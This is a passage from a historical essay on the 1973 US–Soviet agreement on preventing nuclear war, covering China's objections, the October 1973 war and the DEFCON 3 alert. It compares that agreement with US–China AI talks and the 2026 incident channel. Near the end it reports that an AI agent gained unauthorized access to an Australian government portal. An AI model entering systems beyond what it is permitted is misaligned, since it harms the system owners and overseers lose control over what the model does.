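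According to a memorandum by Kissinger, on 29 May he offered Huang Zhen, the head of China's new liaison office in Washington, a joint declaration in return. The two governments could pledge not to negotiate against each other, or not to join an agreement without consulting each other. The next day Nixon told Huang that he was ready to reach a more formal understanding if Zhou and Chairman Mao Zedong approved.

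China refused the declaration on 14 June. Kissinger (1973), in *Cable to David Bruce From Henry A. Kissinger*, told the head of the American liaison office in Beijing that Huang Zhen had received the final text of the nuclear agreement at the same meeting. According to the US State Department, China said the declaration added nothing in principle to the Shanghai Communiqué and would give Moscow "a pretext to peddle its bilateral agreements and Asian security system". The "Asian security system" was Brezhnev's plan for a collective security arrangement in Asia, which Beijing saw as a way to surround China.

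China's reasoning was sound, because signing a special declaration with one superpower would make it harder to explain why it would not sign one with the other, or why the two superpowers should not sign one between themselves. For example, on the same day, just before Brezhnev left for the United States, Gromyko offered the Chinese ambassador a twenty-year non-aggression treaty. The Chinese rejected that too, in a note that Kissinger included in his cable of 19 June. They pointed out that a friendship treaty of 1950 was still in force, so a new promise not to attack would imply that the old one was worthless. They also complained that Moscow had spent more than three years blocking an agreement to separate troops in the disputed border areas. Beijing saw the proposed treaty as a way for Moscow to look peaceful while avoiding that step.

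### Nixon's unilateral pledges

Since China would not sign anything, Nixon made the promises alone. Nixon, in *Letter From President Nixon to Chinese Premier Zhou En-lai*, dated 19 June, wrote that the agreement conferred "no special rights" on either power and pledged that the United States would

- oppose any policy that aimed at hegemony or at isolating China;
- keep its existing vote at the United Nations on banning nuclear weapons, which was to abstain;
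- discuss any consultation under Article IV fully with China before starting it, and let China give its view before concluding it;
- never join the Soviet Union in a move under the agreement over a dispute to which China was a party.

The promise about Article IV offered China real consultation, which the agreement itself gave to no excluded state. Neither Scheel nor Leber took home to Bonn an assurance that went as far. When Huang Zhen said the letter was very clear, Kissinger told him that the Americans considered it an obligation.

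Nixon's promise to China also had a firmer legal basis than a private letter might suggest. The Americans took Article VI of the 1973 Agreement to cover obligations in presidential letters, and Nixon wrote his three days before the signing. On that reading, the Agreement left his promise intact, though there is no sign that Moscow accepted the reading or knew about the letter.

Nixon might have been unable to keep the promise in a real crisis. Article IV required him to begin talks with Moscow immediately, but he had told Zhou that he would first hold a full discussion with Beijing. He could not have done both if Soviet bombers were on alert. Even if he had telephoned both capitals within the hour and claimed to have kept both promises, Beijing would hardly have considered that a full prior discussion. The letter also contained no promise to defend China.

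### A legal basis for resisting an attack

Nixon's main argument to Zhou was that the Soviet Union could not start a war without violating the agreement "and thus creating a legal basis for resistance". Before June 1973, a Soviet attack on China would have broken no promise made specifically to the United States. Afterward, a president could tell Congress that such an attack had broken Moscow's word to Americans. Kissinger said he wanted the Soviet Union to have to go straight from relaxation to war, because a long period of tension would obscure who was to blame.

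Kleiman's objection that Moscow could consult Washington and then attack anyway was fair. Soviet leaders who wanted to destroy China's missile sites could tell Washington that China was preparing a provocation, spend a day in urgent talks, declare them a failure, and strike. They would arguably have met the duty to consult, though hardly the duty to make every effort to avert the risk. They could also claim self-defence and dispute whether Article II applied.

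This objection works better for a strike on missile sites than for a slower war fought with tanks in Manchuria or Xinjiang. A strike on missile sites depends on surprise, and if Nixon kept his promise, Beijing would hear of the talks before they began. Moscow would then have to give up either surprise or its claim to have obeyed the agreement. In a slower war, surprise would matter less, and a day of consultation would hinder the Soviet army very little.

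The greater weakness was that having a legal basis for resisting a Soviet attack on China did not mean the United States had decided to resist one. Early in July Kissinger told Huang Zhen at San Clemente that if the Soviet Union attacked, the United States would cut off credits and all economic ties, but that he did not know whether this would be enough. He was only then setting up a secret group of four or five officers to study what else the United States could do. The State Department record shows that he was thinking largely about Congress. He said there would have been "an unbelievable uproar" there if he had publicly called an attack on China a threat to peace without being able to cite the agreement. He asked the Chinese not to tell visiting congressmen that the agreement was "just a scrap of paper", though they were free to criticize it in other ways. Huang replied that in China's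 experience a signed paper meant nothing to the Soviets.

Pentagon planners had gone somewhat further in their planning. Shi cites a 1973 memorandum to Kissinger about the Defense Department's draft nuclear policy. In one hypothetical example, the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear forces and invaded, and Beijing asked for American help. The planners listed possible responses, from nuclear strikes on Soviet-captured airfields in China to B-52 or Polaris missile attacks on bases in the Soviet Union. Shi calls this a plan for a nuclear umbrella. That seems too strong for a hypothetical case in a paper on targeting, but the example does show that American officials had considered fighting on China's side.

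Brezhnev gave the Chinese more reason to worry on 23 June, the day after he signed the agreement. By Kissinger's account to Huang Zhen, Brezhnev told Nixon it would be intolerable if, within 15 years, China had nuclear forces equal to the Soviet Union's in 1973. He formally proposed that the two superpowers co-operate on the problem and exchange information about China's nuclear programme. Nixon and Kissinger refused. Brezhnev then warned of "the most serious consequences" if the United States and China made military arrangements. The new agreement had evidently not changed his aims. But the refusal supported Kissinger's repeated claim that Washington did not need a treaty to establish a condominium, because Moscow kept offering to form one.

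### Zhou, the Foreign Ministry and Mao

Zhou met David Bruce, head of the American liaison office in Beijing, on 25 June. Bruce's report appears in the same set of State Department records as *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1973). Zhou told him that because only the two major powers had taken part in the agreement, other states had grave doubts about whether they wanted to dominate the world. He based the charge of outright domination on Soviet leaders' speeches and did not directly accuse Nixon of it. When Bruce said that the United States would still be obliged to defend NATO and Berlin, Zhou answered that the agreement would then give the world a false sense of security.

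Zhou also repeated a suspicion he attributed to Mao, that if the Soviet Union attacked China, the Americans might stay out and supply the Soviet side, wait until the war had worn it down, and then strike it from behind. Kissinger later told Huang Zhen that the last part might be true, but that the United States would never supply the Soviet Union in such a war. Bruce thought Zhou spoke "in sorrow but not in anger" and already regarded the agreement as settled.

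Zhou had told the Foreign Ministry to study the summit carefully, and Zhang Zai, a deputy division head, wrote up the discussion. The ministry's internal bulletin published the paper on 28 June. According to Shi, the ministry's analysts wrote that the agreement had made the superpowers' conduct more deceptive and strengthened the atmosphere of joint US–Soviet domination. Zhou called the paper worth studying and not badly written.

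Mao crudely rejected the bulletin when his interpreters read it to him at the beginning of July. On 4 July he complained to two senior colleagues that he had always spoken of great upheaval, great division and great realignment, and now the Foreign Ministry had suddenly come up with a great deception and a great domination. He said its officials were looking at the surface of events and missing the substance. He thought the superpowers' rivalry mattered more than anything they had signed. Zhou had already withdrawn the bulletin on 3 July and taken the main responsibility for the mistake.

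Yet Mao praised the record of Zhou's talk with Bruce, which also included a warning about domination. He may have judged the talk and the paper for Chinese diplomats differently because they had different purposes. Telling Bruce that the world suspected his government put pressure on Washington, while the paper was supposed to describe the world as it was. This would also explain why Beijing accused Washington of nuclear hegemony in May and Mao dismissed much the same idea in July, but he may also have paid little attention to the wording of the May note.

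Domestic politics makes the quarrel harder to interpret. Shi believes that Mao distrusted Zhou and feared that after Mao's death Zhou would reverse the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval Mao had launched in 1966. On 4 July Mao also warned that the ministry was heading for revisionism, a grave accusation in Chinese politics, and said that he did not bother to read such papers, including Zhou's speeches. So he may have used the bulletin partly to assert his authority over Zhou. He could still have meant what he said about the superpowers, which fitted his existing policy of working with the United States against the Soviet Union.

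### Kissinger's offers in November

A much more serious attack on Zhou, over a different matter, followed Kissinger's visit to Beijing from 10 to 14 November 1973. During the visit, Kissinger again warned of a Soviet strike. Mao was unimpressed and told him that the Soviet Union had great ambitions but too little strength, with only a million troops to cover Japan, the Pacific, China and South Asia. Mao compared China's nuclear weapons to a little finger.

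On the night of 13 November, by Shi's account, Kissinger offered Zhou military help. The United States could supply equipment if a Soviet war against China dragged on. Before any war, it could pass on satellite warnings of missile launches within minutes, over a special line to Beijing, and provide some radar technology. To hide the line's purpose, the two governments could sign an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war like the one Washington had with Moscow. Kissinger was again proposing a formal document between the two countries, five months after China had refused one.

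Zhou was interested. The next morning he said that co-operation on early warning would help China greatly if nobody discovered it, and he named the people who would handle it on his side, but he agreed to nothing definite. Kissinger left two draft agreements, which Beijing never took up. From 21 November the Politburo met nightly to denounce Zhou, and Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, accused him of "right capitulationism". The charge was that he had yielded to the Americans and considered their protection without asking Mao. In July Mao had rebuked him for nearly the opposite, a paper that made too much of American collusion with Moscow. Both charges came against a background of Mao's distrust of Zhou.

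### Rivalry or collusion

Later events bore out Mao's reading. The United States refused to act with the Soviet Union against China, and détente broke down by the end of the decade. Washington established full diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1979, and the superpowers kept competing until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Shi also credits Mao with the better strategic judgment.

The Foreign Ministry's paper was less foolish than Mao made it sound, however. It was partly a description of an atmosphere, which Jobert would soon denounce in Paris. It was also right that Moscow wanted a partnership, as Brezhnev's proposals to the Americans show. But the ministry underrated Washington's reason for declining. Kissinger told Huang Zhen on 19 June that it made no sense "to support the stronger against the weaker". If the Soviet Union had destroyed China's nuclear forces, it could have moved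 troops from the Chinese border to Europe, where the United States would have had to face them. That gave Washington a stronger reason to keep its distance from Moscow than anything in Nixon's letter, though only as long as American leaders considered the Soviet Union more dangerous than China.

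## The October 1973 war as a test of the fears

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, less than four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the 1973 Agreement. The Soviet Union armed the attackers and the United States armed Israel, so critics would have expected the two powers to manage this war between themselves. If the critics were right about condominium, Washington and Moscow should have agreed terms in private and imposed them on everyone else. If the Agreement was as empty as Admiral Moorer had suggested, each should have acted alone. American records show some private coordination and some unilateral action.

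### What Moscow knew before the attack

Brezhnev warned Nixon about the Middle East the day after the signing, at the same late-night meeting in San Clemente where he complained about China. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified American records with commentary, quotes him as saying that "we must put this warlike situation to an end" and reports that he asked for agreed principles, including guarantees of Israeli withdrawal. Nixon called the matter urgent but decided nothing. Kissinger noted that it was typical of the Soviets to raise such a subject at the last moment.

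That was a general warning, given before Moscow knew that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had decided on war. On 3 October Sadat told the Soviet ambassador in Cairo that war was imminent but gave no date, and Moscow learned the timing only on the morning of the attack. This account comes from a Soviet journalist in Cairo whom American diplomats took for an intelligence officer, but the Pentagon's official history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, also says that Sadat told the Soviets three days ahead.

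Moscow used the time to start evacuating its advisers' families, and apparently told Washington nothing. On the morning of 6 October, William Quandt of the National Security Council staff was still trying to understand the evacuation. American intelligence thought a quarrel between the Arabs and the Soviets was more likely than a war.

This silence is hard to reconcile with joint rule, since partners would presumably have shared the news. It is less clearly a breach of the agreement, because the duty to consult applied only to a risk of nuclear war involving one of the two powers, and Moscow could argue that a conventional attack in the Sinai posed no such risk. The same wording did not cover Israel's nuclear weapons, since an Israeli nuclear strike on Egypt would not by itself have been a war involving either superpower. By 9 October, according to Burr, the Israeli prime minister, Golda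 Meir, had ordered the arming of Israel's nuclear-capable Jericho missiles, at least partly to influence Washington.

### The ceasefire drafted in Moscow

For the first two weeks the two powers mainly competed. Both flew weapons to their clients, and Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, wanted the American airlift to exceed the Soviet one by 25 per cent. The American airlift eventually carried 22,395 tons. Jobert told the French parliament on 17 October that Brezhnev and Kissinger were "shaking hands while sending thousands of tons of arms by air". He had a point about hypocrisy, but the airlifts are poor evidence of collusion because the two governments were arming opposite sides.

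The pattern changed when Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal and Sadat began to want a ceasefire. On 19 October Brezhnev wrote to Nixon about the responsibility of "our two powers" to keep events within limits, and asked him to send Kissinger to Moscow. While Kissinger was there, Nixon sent him an instruction that would have confirmed Jobert's worst suspicions. Nixon thought that neither the Israelis nor the Arabs would be rational, so Washington and Moscow had to "bring the necessary pressures on our respective friends" and impose a permanent settlement. Burr calls this an instruction to establish a condominium, which Nixon had told Pompidou in May he would fight.

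Kissinger replied that he was shocked by the instruction, and he ignored it. He said that carrying it out would wreck his remaining bargaining leverage, and he wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the peace talks. So Nixon wanted something close to joint rule, at least that weekend, and his Secretary of State was able to stop it largely because Watergate had left Nixon too weak to insist.

Kissinger and Brezhnev reached a narrower agreement. On 21 October they drafted a ceasefire resolution for the UN Security Council in a four-hour meeting. That evening Kissinger met for fifteen minutes with the ambassadors of Britain, France and Australia, which were all on the Council. He told them that anyone who wanted a quick end to the fighting "would presumably desist from trying to make amendments". Haig told the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, that the text was "etched in stone". The Council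 adopted it within hours as Resolution 338.

The way the United States and the Soviet Union arranged the ceasefire resolution is the best evidence for condominium in the war. Britain and France could have vetoed the resolution, but the two powers had informed them of it without consulting them. The Soviet leaders went ahead although Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, now wanted to keep fighting for the Golan Heights. In Tel Aviv the next day, Kissinger found resentment at an American and Soviet "dictate". Two days earlier, he had agreed with Brezhnev that it was important to end "slanderous allegations" that their governments dictated to others.

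Sadat had been begging for a ceasefire, and Kissinger undermined the one he had just negotiated. He told the American ambassador at the United Nations not to hurry, and told the Israelis he would understand if they needed a little more time. In Tel Aviv he assured Meir that there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if her troops moved overnight while he was flying home. He told her American strategy was to "keep the Arabs down and the Russians down". Israeli forces went on to surround Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 men on the east bank of the canal. Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had made a secret deal in Tel Aviv, which was close to the truth.

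### Brezhnev's message of 24 October

The two powers sponsored a second ceasefire resolution on 23 October, but the fighting continued. The next day Sadat publicly asked for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire. That evening, in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that the two countries urgently send military contingents to Egypt together. He wrote that if Nixon found it impossible to act jointly, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

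Brezhnev appealed to "an understanding with you which we value highly", which was to act jointly, and said that sending troops would be a good example of it. He did not name the 1973 Agreement, and may have meant that, the Moscow talks, or the relationship in general. Whichever he meant, he was offering the Americans a joint military intervention in a third country. Critics of the agreement had warned of this, although here the third country had asked for the intervention.

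The threat was probably a bluff. According to Victor Israelyan, a Soviet official who later wrote about the crisis (cited in Burr), Brezhnev added the sentence about unilateral action himself, and nobody in the Politburo intended to send troops. The Office of the Secretary of Defense history also finds no serious Soviet plan to intervene. *Brezhnev and Nixon* (Radchenko 2018), a newspaper article based on newly declassified documents, concludes that Soviet behaviour in the war was "simply a case of bad crisis management" and not an attempt to undercut American influence.

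Officials in Washington could not know this. Moorer pointed out that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. The Soviet airlift had also stopped, so its aircraft might be free to carry troops.

### How Washington decided on the alert

Kissinger asked Haig whether to wake Nixon, who was distraught over Watergate, and Haig said no. In a second call, at 10.20 p.m., Kissinger said the Soviets had found "a cripple facing impeachment" and asked why they shouldn't go in. Twenty minutes later seven officials, none of them elected, met in the White House Situation Room, including Kissinger, Schlesinger, Moorer and CIA director William Colby.

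They decided to raise American forces around the world to DEFCON 3, a level of readiness for war with the Soviet Union last reached during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Moorer issued the order at 11.41 p.m. The group then worried that Moscow might not notice in time, so they also moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and put the 82nd Airborne Division on alert.

Accounts conflict on Nixon's part in the alert. He told reporters on 26 October that he had ordered it himself. JTA's *Kissinger*, a news agency report of Kissinger's 25 October press conference, gives the official version, in which Nixon acted at 3 a.m. on the unanimous opinion of the National Security Council. Schlesinger later remembered Haig leaving the meeting and returning with the president's decisions. But transcripts of Kissinger's calls with Haig, made at the time, show the two men deciding not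 to wake Nixon. The Office of the Secretary of Defense history suggests that Haig was pretending to have consulted Nixon, or that Schlesinger misremembered in a way that protected the president. Nixon approved the measures the next morning.

The group also wrote a reply to Brezhnev in Nixon's name, which reached the Soviet embassy at 5.40 a.m. In it they refused the joint force, offered a few non-combat observers instead, and warned of "incalculable consequences" if Moscow acted alone. They argued that unilateral action would violate the Basic Principles of 1972 and Article II of the 1973 Agreement, on refraining from force. This was close to what Kissinger had promised the Chinese, that the Agreement would provide a legal basis for resisting the Soviet Union. But the letter came six hours after the alert, which Kissinger was relying on to shock Moscow. Burr notes that the letter also left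 out the passage in the Basic Principles against seeking unilateral advantage, which neither government was observing.

Neither message mentioned the duty to consult in Article IV, although by midnight the two powers' relations surely appeared to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. The Americans put their nuclear forces on alert before they answered Brezhnev's letter, and none of the officials in the Situation Room seems to have treated the agreement as a reason to wait. Leber could take some reassurance from that, although an alert is a much smaller step than using nuclear weapons.

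Brezhnev decided to ignore the alert and let Nixon cool down. In his answer on 25 October, he did not mention acting alone and said that 70 Soviet observers were already on their way. Dobrynin (1973) recorded in *Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* that Kissinger was clearly pleased and admitted he had not been completely sure the Soviets would react this way. Earlier that day, when Dobrynin telephoned to complain, Kissinger had told him that "domestic considerations" were behind the alert. At noon Kissinger told reporters it was a symptom of the country's troubles that anyone could even suggest the alert had domestic motives.

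### When the allies heard

The allies learned of the alert only after it was in force. The times below are in Washington time and come from Burr, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and a list of American documents in the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October, 9.35 p.m. | Dobrynin reads Brezhnev's message to Kissinger |
| 10.40 p.m. | The Situation Room meeting begins |
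| 11.41 p.m. | Moorer orders the alert |
| 11.55 p.m. | Kissinger sends a message to Sadat in Nixon's name |
| 25 October, 5.40 a.m. | The Soviet embassy receives the American reply |
| After 5.40 a.m. | Kissinger cables Rumsfeld, asking him to brief NATO in confidence |
| After 6.41 a.m. | The NATO allies receive notice, more than seven hours after the order |
| Noon | Kissinger holds a press conference |
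| 4.45 p.m. | Kissinger gives Huang Zhen an account of the night |
| 26 October | The North Atlantic Council holds two tense sessions |

Washington sent a message to Sadat, who was at war with Israel, an American client, six or seven hours before it sent one to NATO. Moscow also got its answer before NATO heard anything. Kissinger's cable to Rumsfeld, the US ambassador to NATO, did not mention DEFCON 3 because Kissinger still thought he could keep the alert secret. He later learned from the radio that it was public.

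Britain may have been a partial exception. The Office of the Secretary of Defense history says Washington consulted Britain alone beforehand, but this is doubtful. The calls between Kissinger and Cromer that historians cite for that night are dated 25 October, after the order had gone out, and a British news report in January 2004 described Britain as uninformed. At most, London probably got early notice of a decision the Americans had already made.

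The French ambassador, François de Rose, was the most outspoken critic in the North Atlantic Council, but others joined him. The Belgian representative, André de Staercke, had already told Rumsfeld on 16 October that consultation was "an essential part of solidarity". Rumsfeld reported with some sympathy that most of the allies were embarrassed to know so little about the American talks with Moscow, and that the late notice of the alert had made them "feel irrelevant".

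The French ambassador in Washington, Jacques Kosciusko-Morizet, complained directly to Kissinger about the lack of consultation on both the alert and the latest American resolution at the United Nations. Kissinger admitted that "perhaps we should have told you", but said the Europeans had behaved "not as friends but as hostile powers".

West Germany had a more specific grievance, which was that the Americans had been loading weapons onto Israeli ships at the German port of Bremerhaven without telling Bonn. It protested once there was a ceasefire. Kissinger told the West German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, that he was astounded. Von Staden answered that communication had been a serious problem for two weeks, and that the allies' policies would be less likely to diverge if Washington informed them sooner. Kissinger conceded this might be so, "unless our underlying philosophies were divergent".

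European and American interests did diverge during the war. James Prior, a Conservative politician close to Heath, told the American ambassador in London on 18 October that the war was very difficult for Britain because of Arab oil and British business in Arab countries. Britain discouraged the use of its bases for the American airlift to Israel. West Germany resisted Arab pressure and let the Americans use their German bases until the ceasefire, so the Office of the Secretary of Defense history is wrong to say that every NATO ally except Portugal refused its territory. Kissinger therefore had some reason to think that consulting the Europeans would mostly produce objections. This explains his conduct but hardly answers the complaint, because consultation has to include governments that are likely to object.

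### Collusion, rivalry and the missing voice

The alert weakened the charge of collusion. Brezhnev had offered a joint intervention, and Washington responded by preparing its forces for war with the Soviet Union. The alert, the rival airlifts and Kissinger's encouragement to Israel show that the two governments were mostly trying to gain at each other's expense.

The superpowers worked together when they feared either a direct clash or a client's collapse. Late on 26 October Kissinger gave Israel until eight the next morning to let food and medicine through to the Third Army, and sent Dinitz a copy of Brezhnev's latest protest to reinforce the demand. On 27 October Nixon, in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, defended the alert and in the same paragraph reaffirmed "joint cooperation". He also preferred UN troops and observers from countries that were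 not permanent members of the Security Council. This kept Soviet soldiers out of Egypt, but also French and British ones, and Jobert was soon asking for permanent members to be included.

The war greatly strengthened the allies' complaint that they had no voice. They had reason to make it both when the superpowers co-operated in Moscow and when they confronted each other four days later, so the alert could confirm this complaint even while disproving the other charge. The alert may also have shifted European fears from abandonment towards entrapment. In the summer, West Germans had worried that the United States would hesitate to risk nuclear war on their behalf. Now it had accepted some risk of nuclear war over Egypt, and American forces on German soil would have been an obvious target.

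Rumsfeld recommended early action on the allies' complaints. Efforts to repair relations ended in June 1974 with NATO's Ottawa Declaration, which addressed consultation, the American commitment to Europe and the British and French nuclear forces. A promise to consult would have been hard to keep on the night of the alert, when the order came only an hour after the meeting began. It would have been much easier to keep before the Moscow talks, since Kissinger knew on 19 October that he was going there to negotiate a ceasefire.

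### What became of the agreement

American officials did not conclude from the war that détente had failed. During the fighting, Rumsfeld told the allies that détente had to be "a two-way street", and suggested slowing the European security conference or using economic measures if Moscow damaged Western interests. But on 23 October Kissinger told his staff that the war could easily have escalated without the close relationship with the Soviet Union. Burr agrees that détente prevented a serious clash. Neither credits the agreement itself, and the two leaders could have written to each other without it.

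The Soviet Union seems to have valued the text more as something to show other governments. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, probably written in the summer or early autumn of 1973, Iklé told Kissinger that Moscow had asked Britain to accede to the agreement and might approach others, or seek an endorsement from the UN General Assembly. He suspected that Moscow wanted to isolate Peking. Britain had helped to draft the pact that Moscow was inviting it to join, though few people in either capital would have known this.

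Iklé stressed the agreement's "uniquely bilateral nature" and wanted to tell the Soviets firmly that it was not open to anyone else, and that neither side should seek endorsements without the other's consent. This was a sensible way to block a Soviet campaign against China, but it also meant that an excluded state could not end its exclusion by signing. On 10 November, two weeks after the alert, a member of Kissinger's staff noted that the memorandum needed no further action. The United States registered the agreement with the United Nations on 12 February 1974.

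## The US–China arrangements on AI compared with the 1973 text

The United States and China have no AI agreement comparable to the one Nixon and Brezhnev signed. By early December 2026 they had a statement their presidents affirmed in 2024, two parallel announcements from September 2026, and an American official's account of what their leaders agreed in November. In 1973 the agreement's eight articles gave Leber enough text to take seven written questions to Washington, but an ally today would have trouble finding a clause to question. As in 1973, though, two powers are discussing a technology that affects other states without including them.

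### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials. The staffing reflected different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side wanted a specialized channel for managing risk, while the Chinese side saw the talks as one pillar of the wider relationship. The Chinese approach gives other states more reason to worry, because the two governments could trade concessions on AI for concessions on other issues.

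In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new round of talks. The presidents did not define human control, so it is unclear whether software could, for instance, recommend a launch that an officer then approved. The statement seems unlikely to have hurt any ally, because it concerned each power's own weapons and left the United States as free as before to use them in an ally's defence. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the talks modest. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration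 in Washington.

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said just after the summit that the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers. The spokesperson's statement resembles Brezhnev's remark about the "special responsibility" of the two superpowers, which Beijing in 1973 would have called hegemony.

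Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent runs the talks for the United States. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Because the same officials are bargaining over tariffs and discussing AI safety, they can more easily exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other.

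Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, noted that it ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The two governments then published separate lists of results. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), AI comes seventh, between counter-narcotics and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The entry has three parts:

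- a China–US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI";
- a next exchange in November 2026;
- "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", which is the incident channel.

The American version is nearly identical, except that it refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and has the next exchange happening "by" November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions, explains that SI is Trump's preferred name for AI. The difference in name probably doesn't matter for now, but it could if a later official decided that an ordinary AI accident was not an SI incident and so did not call for a warning.

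Few details of the incident channel are public. Bessent has said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report of 11 November, quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched it. But EconoTimes still described the November talks as due on the 17th, and the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting two days later does not mention a session. Bessent may have meant only that the arrangement now existed. The September announcements refer to the "next" exchange, so the talks in New York were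 presumably the first.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the fuller quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This second rule is narrower, because it would allow AI to act autonomously in anything short of a major military action, while the first would require a person in every military decision that involves AI, even a drone's choice of route.

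The Chinese record supports neither rule directly. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for co-ordination to keep AI "always" under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out on 28 November that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In 1973 the allies could check Kissinger's press conferences against a text, but for Shenzhen they have only Bessent's interview. It would be unwise to treat the understanding as more than a shared sentiment until Beijing confirms it.

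### The articles side by side

The table sets the three US–China arrangements against the articles of the 1973 Agreement that caused the most argument.

| Subject | 1973 Agreement | Lima statement, November 2024 | AI Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed and published agreement | Affirmation by both presidents | Separate announcements; no joint text is public | Bessent's account; no text is public |
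| Restraint (Articles I and II) | Act so as to exclude nuclear war; refrain from force where peace is at risk | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | None | Keep humans involved in military decisions |
| Duty to consult (Article IV) | Immediate and urgent | None | Exchanges of views, but no stated duty in an emergency | None known |
| Trigger (Article IV) | An apparent risk of nuclear war | None | An "AI incident", with no public definition | None known |
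| Scope beyond the two parties (Article IV) | Includes crises between other states | None; each power's own decisions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Right to inform others (Article V) | Free to inform allies, the UN and other governments | No provision | No provision | None known |
| Existing obligations (Article VI) | Protected | No provision | No provision | None known |

The most important difference, shown in the row on consultation, is that Article IV obliged Washington and Moscow to consult each other, while the incident channel, as Washington and Beijing have described it, is a means of sending a warning. If an American company lost control of a model, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened and do nothing more. No published wording obliges the two to agree on what to do next.

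The Chinese ministry also announced that the Chinese and American militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This memorandum may come closer to Article IV than the AI Dialogue does. If it covered clashes involving other countries, such as a collision between Chinese and Philippine ships, it would raise the 1973 fear of condominium more directly.

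The gaps in the last two rows are less worrying than they look. Unlike the 1973 Agreement, an exchange of views on AI does not seem to interfere with any alliance, so it does not yet need a savings clause. The lack of an equivalent to Article V matters more. Under what has been announced so far, the United States is free to pass a Chinese warning on to Tokyo or London but not required to, and Beijing could ask for confidentiality in return for speaking frankly.

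In June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If that happened again after the channel opened, and the agent was still active, the company could tell Washington, and Washington could warn Beijing, because the agent might reach Chinese systems next and Chinese officials might mistake it for an American attack. That would be a good use of the channel. But while the agreement would provide for warning Beijing, Australia, whose systems the agent had already entered, would have to rely on its other ties with the United States, or on the company, for the same information.

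### Signs of rivalry

A week after the September announcements, Trump publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he instead announced a voluntary accord that the leaders of six major American technology companies had signed. He had earlier dismissed warnings about AI's existential dangers as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media voiced a similar suspicion, accusing Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to give the United States the advantage.

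The competition over chips continued too. Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two leaders did not settle the dispute there (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The United States has also been organizing its allies' supply chains with China in mind. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the materials, chips and other inputs that AI needs. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign it.

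US efforts to deny China chips are good evidence that the two countries are not jointly ruling AI, since a government that wanted a condominium would be unlikely to withhold chips from its partner. But rivalry between two powers does little to give other states a voice, as the ceasefire drafted in Moscow in October 1973 showed. Two governments can compete over chips one week and agree on a rule about incidents the next, and other states may have no part in either decision.

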